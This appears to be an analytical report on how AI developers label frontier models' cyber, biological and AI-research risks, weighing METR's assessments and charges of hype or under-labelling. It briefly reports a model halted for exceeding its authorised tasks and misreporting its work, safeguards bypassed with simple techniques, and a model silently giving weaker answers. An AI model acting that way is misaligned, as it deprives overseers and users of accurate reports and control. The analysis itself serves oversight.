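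Zhipu did treat the model as risky. It writes in the model card, *GLM-5.3*, that the model's cyber ability "developed faster than we expected" during training. Zhipu held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Gabriel Wagner of the consultancy Concordia AI told Baptista and Chen that he knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly delaying an open release for safety reasons.

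*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that the delay was temporary, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register for their most capable hacking models. The delay also didn't achieve much, if Anthropic's tests are right. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

GLM-5.3 would probably be rated High in cybersecurity on OpenAI's scale. It can find flaws and build exploits by itself, and OpenAI was already treating its own leading models as High four months before GLM-5.3 appeared. The main evidence against this rating is GLM-5.3's weak result on long attacks. Irregular compared its progress on them to a pattern that began with GPT-5.2, which was not labeled High.

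Anthropic's models have no formal cyber label either, so a comparison with Mythos alone would miss this. Two models of similar ability can therefore have the same label, different labels or none, depending on which company made them. Counting only the companies that publish tiers makes high labels look more universal than they are, and leaves out some models that should probably have a high label.

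The pattern predates GLM-5.3. CAISI judged its predecessor, GLM-5.2, to be about as good at cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, a model four months older. AISI, the UK institute, agreed on narrow tasks but judged GLM-5.2 to be level with the older Opus 4.5 on long attacks, so it estimated a lag of four to seven months. It had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

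### Green and yellow zones in Shanghai

The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, avoids this problem by applying a single scale to many companies' models. Its framework has a yellow line for early warning and a red line for intolerable risk. Models in the green zone need only routine monitoring. Those in the yellow zone need stronger protections and a controlled release, and work on a model in the red zone should stop.

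In July 2025 the laboratory reported that every leading model it had tested was green or yellow, with none crossing a red line. No model crossed the yellow line in cybersecurity or AI research, but most were yellow in persuasion. In biology and chemistry, the laboratory could not rule out that most were yellow, and it thought a firmer claim would need more detailed study.

The yellow zone is roughly comparable to High, since both call for extra protections before a wide release. That same month, OpenAI gave ChatGPT agent its first High label in biology. So an outside laboratory with no product to promote in this comparison was at least as ready as OpenAI to suspect a biological risk, and it suspected one in most of the models it tested. Its biology results don't separate strong models from weak ones very well either.

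The February 2026 version is less useful for tracking labels. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Zhipu's GLM-4.7. They updated five areas of risk, but not biology. Their summary focuses on new experiments and ways to reduce risks and, unlike the earlier one, doesn't sort the models into zones.

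The cyber results do fit OpenAI's labels. Liu and colleagues report that models quickly solved easy and moderate capture-the-flag challenges but consistently failed those that needed long planning or complex reverse engineering, and rarely recovered from a failed first attempt. OpenAI had left GPT-5.2 below High, which is reasonable for a model with these limits.

### What became of the precautionary labels

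The table follows eight precautionary labels, counting each model and domain separately.

| Model and label | First applied | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, ASL-3 | May 2025 | Anthropic said it might lift the protections; it judged that its September 2026 models had CB-1 abilities |
| ChatGPT agent, High in biology | July 2025 | OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High the next month |
| GPT-5, High in biology | August 2025 | OpenAI gave later models the same label |
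| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, High in biology (three labels) | June 2026 | OpenAI treated updated versions of Sol and Luna as High in August |
| GPT-6 Astra, High in biology | September 2026 | OpenAI wrote that the GPT-6.2 models "meet" the threshold, without clearly better scores |
| GPT-6 Astra, Critical in cybersecurity | August 2026 | OpenAI confirmed it in September |

Later evidence about the same model confirmed one of the eight labels, Astra's for cybersecurity. The other seven are all for biology, where a firm answer would take a large laboratory study. The 2025 laboratory trial included Opus 4 and GPT-5, but it was too small to rule out high risk from either model.

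Anthropic's finding about its 2026 models doesn't confirm the label on Opus 4, because a later model can cross a threshold that an earlier one never reached. The firmer wording for GPT-6.2 doesn't confirm Astra's biology label either.

OpenAI published a decision for each of its seven labels, so none of them passed to a new model without review. It issued another decision when it updated Sol and Luna in August, only weeks after the first. But the reviews can be repetitive. OpenAI's reasons for the GPT-5.6 biology label were almost the same as its later reasons for Astra, and both included three out of four tests above their thresholds. Unless the tests change, reviews like this will nearly always lead to the same label.

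Withdrawing a label would be good evidence that a developer had been too cautious. Keeping one isn't good evidence that the caution was justified, because a company that already sells a stronger model has little reason to retest the old one. Removing the old model's label would save little money and would expose the company to criticism if someone later misused the model.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer has given ten models precautionary labels, later retests each model with a probability of 10%, and always gets the right answer from a retest. If 80% of the labels are wrong, the developer has an 8% chance of withdrawing each one and a 0.92¹⁰, or about 43%, chance of withdrawing none. If only 20% are wrong, the chance of withdrawing none is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. Someone who initially thought the two cases equally likely would, after seeing no withdrawals, give the 20% case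 a probability of about 65%.

With a retest probability of 1%, the same person would move only from 50% to about 51.5%. A long run of unwithdrawn labels is therefore informative only if the developer has retested its old models, and people outside the company would know this only if it published the retests.

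## Are models labelled too low for their ability to do AI research?

Critics of the labels for AI research ability mostly complain that high ones come too late. GPT-6.2 Astra is the only released OpenAI model with an elevated label for this ability, and Anthropic hasn't placed any individual model above its threshold. Yet AI already does a lot of the research at both companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. It warns that the trend could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor.

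Code output is a poor measure of research progress, because engineers with a fast assistant may write a lot of code they wouldn't have bothered with before. Both companies' thresholds are instead about how much AI contributes to research as a whole.

### How much faster is fast enough?

Anthropic's threshold has two conditions, set out in the version of its policy that took effect in July 2026 (cited in Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). First, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. Second, it must be plausible that AI's research work caused the speed-up, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs. Cotra works at METR, which studied Anthropic's progress, but didn't take part in that study.

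OpenAI's High tier is equivalent to giving every researcher a very good engineer as an assistant, which sounds like a lower bar than doubling the pace of progress. Cotra's reasoning about research labour gives a rough way to check this.

Models improve partly because developers train them with more computing power and partly because researchers find better methods. Suppose that better methods account for 60% of normal progress. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, doubling total progress requires the methods to improve *m* times as fast, where

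0.4 + 0.6 × *m* = 2,

so *m* is about 2.7. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally and that only labour increases, which means that progress on methods grows with the square root of labour. Making it 2.7 times as fast would then take about 2.7², or seven, times as much labour. Cotra's own range is four to nine times, rising to perhaps ten after several months of fast progress have used up the easier ideas. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

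Giving every researcher an assistant would roughly double the labour. By the same calculation, methods would improve √2, or 1.41, times as fast, and total progress would be 0.4 + 0.6 × 1.41, or about 1.25, times as fast. OpenAI's High tier would therefore correspond to a speed-up of about 25%, compared with 100% for Anthropic's threshold. The calculation is very simple, but the gap is large enough that a company could be well past OpenAI's threshold without reaching Anthropic's.

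### From automation to acceleration

Anthropic did not always judge its models by a doubling in its risk reports. In the February 2026 report, it argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR (2026) reviewed that report in May and objected that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it.

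METR also faulted Anthropic for relying on a small survey of its staff and for counting one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but mostly because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

By the August report, Anthropic was comparing its speed-up with a factor of two. A model that made research go 2.2 times as fast but couldn't finish a project without people would be far below a threshold for full automation but above one for doubling the pace. If Anthropic had assessed this model in both February and August, its result would have changed from "below" to "above" without any improvement in the model.

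The question changed, so this isn't drift, in which a developer accepts weaker evidence under the same written standard. The new question is arguably better, since a company could lose control of fast-moving research that still involves people. But the change explains some of the difference between Anthropic's reassuring report in February and its announcement in November. Comparing August with November is fairer, because Anthropic used a factor of two both times.

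### August to November 2026

In its public August report, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less certain in a private version that METR read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

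| Date (2026) | Source of the finding | Finding on AI research |
|---|---|---|
| August 14 | Anthropic's risk report | Faster, but not by a factor of two |
| September 1 | Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Effect on the pace "in line with current trends" |
| September 3 | OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra | Below High |
| September 22 | Anthropic's card for Opus 5.5 | No sustained doubling |
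| Early November | Anthropic's securities filing | "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 5 | METR's assessment of Anthropic | Progress about twice as fast as before |
| November 9 | Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.2 | Model hasn't met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| November 10 | Anthropic's amended filing | Company has met the threshold |
| November 17 | OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 | Astra at High, Sol below |

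On September 1, Anthropic also judged that its newest model was still well below the company's human researchers and engineers, and METR's outside testing was consistent with that. But "in line with current trends" isn't much reassurance, because if the trend itself is speeding up, every new model can be in line with it while the company moves past a doubling.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the Opus 5.5 card estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, or 50%. This was below Anthropic's threshold but at least twice the 25% that the rough calculation gives for OpenAI's High tier. Earlier that September, OpenAI had placed GPT-6 Astra below High. GPT-6 Astra may have helped OpenAI's researchers much less than Claude helped Anthropic's, or the calculation may set the High tier too low. If neither is true, OpenAI's label was too low.

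In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low. But METR thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time", and that the August report had understated the acceleration.

### How METR measured the pace

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of the question so far. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the staff interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

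The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. METR found that this number has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR also considered evidence it couldn't publish, and judges overall that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. It wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

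The interval excludes an unchanged pace, but it doesn't settle whether the pace has doubled. Alternative choices in METR's analysis give results from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

A single jump could also look like a lasting acceleration. If one unusually good model gave a company an extra year's worth of progress and its pace otherwise stayed the same, its progress would double that year and return to normal the next. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could explain them this way, with the jump at Mythos. Including recent internal models makes that explanation much harder to defend, and raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

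METR doesn't seem to have sought this result. Mowshowitz reports that its team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR takes no payment for its work and relies on donations, although AI companies give it free use of their models. One team member declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

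### Did AI cause the speed-up?

METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. That seems enough to meet the second condition, which, as Cotra summarises it, requires only that AI plausibly explains the acceleration. Someone who reads Anthropic's threshold as a doubling from AI alone could argue that the company hasn't reached it, because if the pace has doubled, AI's 80% share would have raised it to only 1.8 times the old pace.

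A new training method can produce a similar speed-up even if people do the research. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration in three of four measures of progress since 2023, which seemed to come from reasoning models, the kind that work through a problem before answering. These models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. METR thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, though it is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause it.

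The result also depends on the baseline. METR compared recent progress with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, but Anthropic's threshold refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If the fastest progress in that period was 20% above the average, 1.9 times the average would be only 1.6 times the fastest rate. METR gives an unusually slow historical rate as one reason its estimate could be too high. The estimate could also be too low, for example if full automation is closer than it seems.

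Outsiders can't resolve most of this because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The missing material includes estimates of progress in algorithms, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration are also missing, so the public can examine some of the evidence that the pace increased but almost none about what caused it.

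Anthropic's reason for the redactions is believable, since a list of what makes its models improve so quickly would be valuable to its competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted evidence. But it says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another group with the same access might have reached a different figure. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion about the split.

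### What the agents can finish alone

*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, which OpenAI posted on November 18, 2026, gives more direct figures on the company's own research. It estimates that in October OpenAI's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

The practical benefit may have grown faster than the success rate. Suppose each task would take a person three hours, and checking the agent's work takes half an hour whether or not it succeeded. At a 23% success rate, giving the agent a task saves 0.23 × 3 − 0.5 hours on average, or about 11 minutes. At 46% it saves about 53 minutes, nearly five times as much. The half-hour is invented, but some checking is always necessary, and it takes up much of the time saved when agents usually fail.

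The figures cover only the tasks that researchers chose to hand over. Part of the increase may come from researchers learning which tasks suit the agents. The increase could also understate the improvement, if researchers now hand over harder work because they trust the agents more. Success rates also vary widely by type of work, with 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

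The 46% figure is consistent with a label on either side of OpenAI's High threshold. An engineer who finished fewer than half of such tasks alone wouldn't be very good, but an agent can be a useful assistant without working alone, and one researcher can run several at once. The figure does make the change of label between GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November look like a response to growing ability, although OpenAI's figure doesn't separate the two models.

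The best evidence against higher labels is that models do poorly on tasks with no simple right answer. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update from METR, concludes that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, and a computer can't easily check whether a research direction is promising.

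METR's pre-release evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2 supports the same conclusion. METR (2026) judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, largely because it did well at speeding up the training of a small language model. But METR still thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. In its study of Anthropic, METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, though researchers saw "signs of life".

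These weaknesses are a good reason to withhold OpenAI's Critical label, which requires full automation, but they are weaker evidence that models fall short of either of the lower thresholds. A research team can work twice as fast with agents that have poor judgement, as long as people choose the experiments and the agents do most of the remaining work.

### Late admission or forecast?

Anthropic based the finding in its November 10 filing on its pace of progress and the models it expects to build, not on results from current models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the finding can be consistent with the previous day's system card, because the card concerned one model and the filing concerned the company's research. Mowshowitz is much more critical, and titled the relevant section of his review of the card "We Are Being Gaslit Here".

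The case for a late admission starts with the private August report, in which Anthropic already considered it plausible that it had passed a factor of two. That would have been enough for a label in biology, where Anthropic labelled Claude Opus 4 because a result just under its limit was too close to rule out the danger. For AI research, its central estimate was just below two, and it told the public that it hadn't reached two.

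Saturated tests also had opposite effects in biology and AI research. When biology tests could no longer show that models were safe, developers applied high labels as a precaution. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests for AI research had also saturated, but that the company kept its "low" risk rating, though with noticeably less conviction.

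One defence of this difference is that a label should depend partly on how much harm could result from wrongly withholding it, and METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk. But an early warning threshold is supposed to come before the danger so that the company has time to prepare, and waiting until the doubling is certain uses up that time.

The timing in November also suggests that Anthropic's judgement changed more than its models did. Within about a week, the company went from saying that it "may imminently meet" the threshold to saying that it had. METR's report came out in between, but it drew on Anthropic's own data, so the numbers can't have surprised the company much.

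On the other hand, the threshold covers progress that Anthropic expects as well as progress it observes, so a forecast can be enough to meet it. Such a forecast is reasonable because METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). If the pace was already close to double and likely to rise, Anthropic didn't need to establish exactly when it passed double.

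On this evidence, the label looks more like a late precaution than pure speculation. By August, Anthropic knew enough to say publicly that it might have reached the threshold, and it is hard to see why it didn't. It did not have proof that AI had doubled the pace, and even METR's November estimate doesn't prove that.

If Anthropic runs its older and future models on the same new, harder benchmarks, the results could show whether the forecast was right. But outsiders would also need to know what pace Anthropic expected and by when, and the forecasts METR saw are redacted.

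## Do developers gain from calling their models dangerous?

Critics more often accuse developers of announcing dangers too eagerly than too slowly, although Anthropic was slow to announce that it had reached its threshold for AI research. A warning that a model can break into well-protected software also advertises the model to customers, and it may frighten a government into writing rules that hurt the developer's competitors.

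### Danger as advertising

The best-known accusations followed Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to give Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers got a similar tool. Bruce Schneier, a prominent security expert, called this "very much a PR play by Anthropic—and it worked" in *On Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing* (2026). He later added that Mythos was no better than other models at finding flaws. NewsX quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, dismissing the alarm as "BS from self-delusion". LeCun's charge differs from Schneier's, since a company that has deluded itself believes its own warnings.

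Marcus describes a routine of "Scare, hype, release" in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*. In 2019, OpenAI initially declined to release its language model GPT-2 in full because of possible misuse, and some of the people behind that announcement later founded Anthropic. Anthropic restricted Mythos, then two months later put a version with added safeguards on general sale. A safety framework prescribes the same sequence, so the release would show insincerity only if the safeguards did very little.

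Quanta Magazine's *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI* (2026) makes the same charge about system cards, which companies publish voluntarily, and suggests that alarming stories in them may be "the best advertising money can't buy". In its GPT-4 card, for example, OpenAI described one of the model's feats without mentioning that the testers had prompted the model and intervened. A similar omission would matter a great deal for a Critical label, but in the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI disclosed the experts' one intervention in the browser test.

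The most concrete evidence for the publicity charge comes from Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a file-transfer program installed on billions of devices. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a Mythos scan of about 178,000 lines of curl's code. The report from the scan listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg's team accepted one, of low severity, and he concluded that the hype had been "primarily marketing".

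However, new flaws are unusually hard to find in curl. Other AI tools had prompted 200 to 300 fixes in the previous eight to ten months, so the easier bugs were already gone when Mythos searched the code. Stenberg acknowledges this, and says that modern AI tools in general are much better at finding flaws than older code scanners. His result is therefore stronger evidence that Mythos isn't special than that it isn't dangerous.

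A larger scan in November had a similar outcome. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that an Anthropic service sent his team 45 claimed vulnerabilities. The team confirmed five and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Stenberg considered the reports high in quality but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities", although curl had also recently tightened its criteria for what counts as one. This is a kind of over-labelling, but it applies to individual flaws rather than to whole models, and Anthropic doesn't seem to say which model the service uses.

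Newport's *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* cites experiments in which small, cheap models also detected flaws that Anthropic had publicised. In one, all eight models tested found Anthropic's showcase example for Mythos, a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. But a flaw is much easier to recognise when someone already knows where to point the model, and finding a flaw is only part of an attack. Even if Schneier is right that other models find flaws just as well, Mythos could still be better at turning them into break-ins, as its results on the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network suggest.

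These critics were all responding to announcements, and Anthropic never gave Mythos a formal cybersecurity tier. Their argument applies even better to OpenAI's Critical label for Astra, which was the first of its kind and certain to attract attention.

### Rules that burden rivals

David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, made the best-known version of the regulatory charge in October 2025. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) quotes him accusing Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy". This means shaping the rules to suit itself, in this case by making them too expensive for start-ups and developers of open models to follow.

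Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, after leaving that job. He said a regulator would be a "DMV for AI", like the American offices that license drivers, and would leave new models waiting in long queues. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) also reports the reply from Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the company tries to propose rules that slow down the largest developers and favour smaller ones. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training, or apply only to the most advanced models.

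The exemptions address Sacks's charge well for start-ups, but less well for large companies that release open models. However large they are, those companies would struggle to follow a rule requiring developers to monitor users, because anyone can run an open model privately. Sacks's charge is therefore plausible as a description of what some rules would do, but it doesn't establish that Anthropic wants the rules for that reason.

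So far, seeming dangerous has hurt Anthropic. On June 12, 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company told Fortune (2026) that it had to switch both models off for everyone because the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including its own staff. DW reports that the government lifted the order on June 30 and had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. The government cited national security, not Anthropic's tiers, but any developer that now announces a dangerous capability has to consider that regulators might restrict its own model first.

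Other critics think that talk of danger prevents regulation. An essay published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute argues that such talk keeps regulators away and gives large companies more control over the technology. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes the linguist Emily Bender on "unsubstantiated claims of power" and lists environmental damage and labour exploitation among the harms these claims obscure. Sacks and these critics could each be right about different companies or different rules. But if warnings count as self-serving whether they lead to more regulation or less, no outcome could be evidence against the charge.

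### The pressure to say less

The opposite charge is that developers avoid high labels, or weaken the requirements that follow from them, because competitors will overtake anyone who slows down. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who knew about the two companies' internal debates. Researchers and other employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and pointed to a recent model whose training it had delayed to improve security.

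The sources are anonymous, and they were describing fears about future decisions more than past ones. But OpenAI's written policy would allow what they fear. AINews pointed out that the April 2025 framework lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. One careless competitor could therefore lead OpenAI to require less of models it labels High, without changing the label.

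METR's complaint that Anthropic understated its research speed-up also fits this charge, as does OpenAI's commercial reason for leaving gpt-oss below High.

### What the Critical label cost OpenAI

An expensive label is a poor way to get publicity, so the cost of Astra's label is relevant to both charges. The Hugging Face break-in in July 2026 and the August 7 finding that Astra might be Critical both raised OpenAI's costs. News reports tended to combine the costs of the two events.

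| Cost | Main cause |
|---|---|
| Investigating the break-in | The incident |
| Stopping research runs in which models could execute code or reach the internet | The incident |
| Pausing some frontier training for two weeks | Mostly the incident |
| Monitoring training and tests that use tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | Mostly the incident |
| Monitoring everything else Astra did with tools, from August 7 | The label |
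| Moving Astra work to the most secure systems | Mostly the label, though the rule covers all cyber work |
| Holding back a large training run until August 28 | Both |
| Delaying Astra's release and limiting access to its cyber abilities | Mostly the label |

The causes in the table are a judgement, because OpenAI gave different accounts of why it paused training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, attributes the pause to both events. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that the company told journalists the same day that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". But on September 1 OpenAI described the pause as a response to the incident, meant to make its training systems more secure. OpenAI would probably have paused even without Astra's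 label.

Outside experts told Fortune that the computing needed to investigate the break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI says its new security work came at "great cost" but hasn't published a total.

The most widely repeated figure is a 20% increase in computing, which Constantin (2026) called "a fifth of the machine" in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI's own estimate is only that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the inference it monitors (inference is running a model, as opposed to updating it). As a hypothetical example, if a company has 100 units of computing and monitors 30 of them, monitoring uses 6 units, or 6% of the total. If the company would monitor 25 of those 30 units even without the high-risk label, the label accounts for only 1 of the 6 units.

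Journalists overstated the label as well as its cost. Forlini wrote on August 18 that OpenAI had determined Astra to be a Critical risk, but OpenAI wrote that day only that the model might have reached that level. A developer can gain publicity when journalists exaggerate its cautious statements.

Some of the burden also falls on users. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks and tasks not obviously connected to cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would prevent some agencies and businesses from finding and fixing their own weaknesses.

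If misuse is rare, even an accurate safeguard can block more harmless tasks than malicious ones. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 tasks are malicious, and that the safeguards stop 95% of those and 1% of the rest. They would stop 95 malicious tasks and 999 legitimate ones, so more than nine in ten blocked tasks would be harmless. These rates are invented, but the problem exists whenever malicious tasks make up a small share of the total.

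Anthropic disclosed a less visible restriction in the system card for Claude Fable 5. Fortune (2026) reports that the model would give weaker answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development, and that a user might not know this was happening. Researchers and developers objected within hours. Anthropic hadn't placed the model above its threshold for AI research, so restrictions don't always result from a high-risk label.

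A developer may delay a release because of how a model behaves rather than because it has a dangerous capability. In late September, OpenAI halted another model because it had problems staying within its authorised tasks and accurately reporting what it had done, according to the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*.

### When a cost makes a label believable

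Economists call an action a costly signal if it is credible because faking it would do the faker more harm than good. A developer whose model is really below the threshold gains from a false high-risk label whenever the publicity and influence are worth more to it than what it loses by using the label. The label is therefore good evidence of capability only if such a developer would lose more than it gained, and if developers with capable models still have a reason to use it.

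This can happen in two ways. The label may cost any developer more than the publicity is worth, so a developer would accept the loss only to prevent harm. Or a false label may cost more than a true one, for example because outside testers would expose it. The figures in the table are invented and are in millions of dollars. They include the assumption that a developer with a capable model also avoids $200 million of expected harm by protecting it.

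| | Publicity | Cost if the label is true | Cost if it is false | Who uses the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap label | 50 | 10 | 10 | Everyone |
| Cost exceeds publicity | 50 | 80 | 80 | Only developers with capable models |
| Testers expose false labels | 100 | 80 | 150 | Only developers with capable models |

A large cost is therefore not enough, because the publicity may be worth even more. Some costs are also smaller for a weak model, which makes them useless as a signal. For example, *Against credulous AI hype* quotes the podcaster Rob Wiblin, who argued that withholding Mythos was very expensive for Anthropic because the model could have pushed the company's annual revenue into the hundreds of billions of dollars. The essay replies that the model may not have been ready. If so, withholding it would have cost Anthropic very little.

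Later revenue figures suggest that the delay was expensive, but less so than Wiblin thought. Kahn cites a Bloomberg report that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in August, after Fable 5 went on sale. If the new models were responsible for the entire $18 billion increase, a two-month delay cost roughly $3 billion in revenue. But investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, so if the publicity raised that valuation by just 1%, shareholders gained nearly $10 billion. Nobody knows how much the publicity actually raised the valuation, so the delay can't show that Anthropic was sincere.

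### High in biology and the first Critical

By late 2026, giving another model a High label in biology required little extra work from OpenAI. The company had been running safeguards against biological misuse for more than a year and mainly had to adapt them to each new model. Outsiders can learn almost nothing from a label that takes so little effort, because a company would give it to a capable model, one whose capability was uncertain, or one it merely wanted to seem capable. Few outsiders could expose a false label, since that would take a large laboratory trial.

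A company gets little publicity from giving its newest model the same biology tier as the last four, so a desire to impress people is a weak explanation for these routine labels. Habit and caution explain them better. The first biology labels in 2025 were more informative, because Anthropic and OpenAI had to add new protections with them.

The first Critical label burdened OpenAI much more than another High label would have. OpenAI restricted its own researchers, released Astra later than it could have, and withheld the model's most marketable cyber abilities from most customers. The label also attracted far more attention than another High label would have. Without figures for the losses or the value of the publicity, nobody can say whether OpenAI lost more than it gained.

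The label required less extra work than it appears to, because OpenAI already had to rebuild its isolation and monitoring after the Hugging Face break-in. Adding Astra to the new system in August took less work than building one for Astra alone. OpenAI restarted the large training run on August 28 and announced four days later, in its firmest statement, that Astra met the threshold. By then it had already done much of what the label required. A careful company would choose that order, but it also fits the charge that competition limits how much a developer will let a label slow it down.

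The label is more credible because others could check it. If Astra hadn't found new flaws, the software's maintainers would have had nothing to fix, and an outside test could have embarrassed OpenAI within weeks. The UK AI Security Institute's later test supported the rating. OpenAI depends on the trust of governments and large customers, so the risk of exposure probably deterred a false label more than the computing bill did.

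If a Critical label is a heavy burden on developers, they probably don't apply it lightly, which makes the label more believable. But the burden also gives a developer with a borderline model a reason to rate it just below Critical, so "below Critical" findings deserve more doubt.

### Why a motive can't settle it

A developer that benefits from a high-risk label benefits whether the label is true or false. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that a model is Critical, and believes its developer would announce a Critical label 90% of the time whether or not the model is Critical. After the announcement, that person should still think the chance is 30%. A strong motive makes the announcement uninformative but doesn't lower the estimate, which has to depend on other evidence.

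The same company may have conflicting motives, such as impressing investors, avoiding export controls, keeping up with competitors and preventing a disaster, so an outsider can find a selfish explanation for whichever label it chooses. Even if Schneier is right that the Mythos announcement was a publicity exercise, the model could still be dangerous. Stenberg's scan is a better kind of criticism because he looked at what the model found. For Astra, a sceptic would need to show that the exploits didn't work, that people helped more than OpenAI disclosed, or that the targets were less hardened than it claimed.
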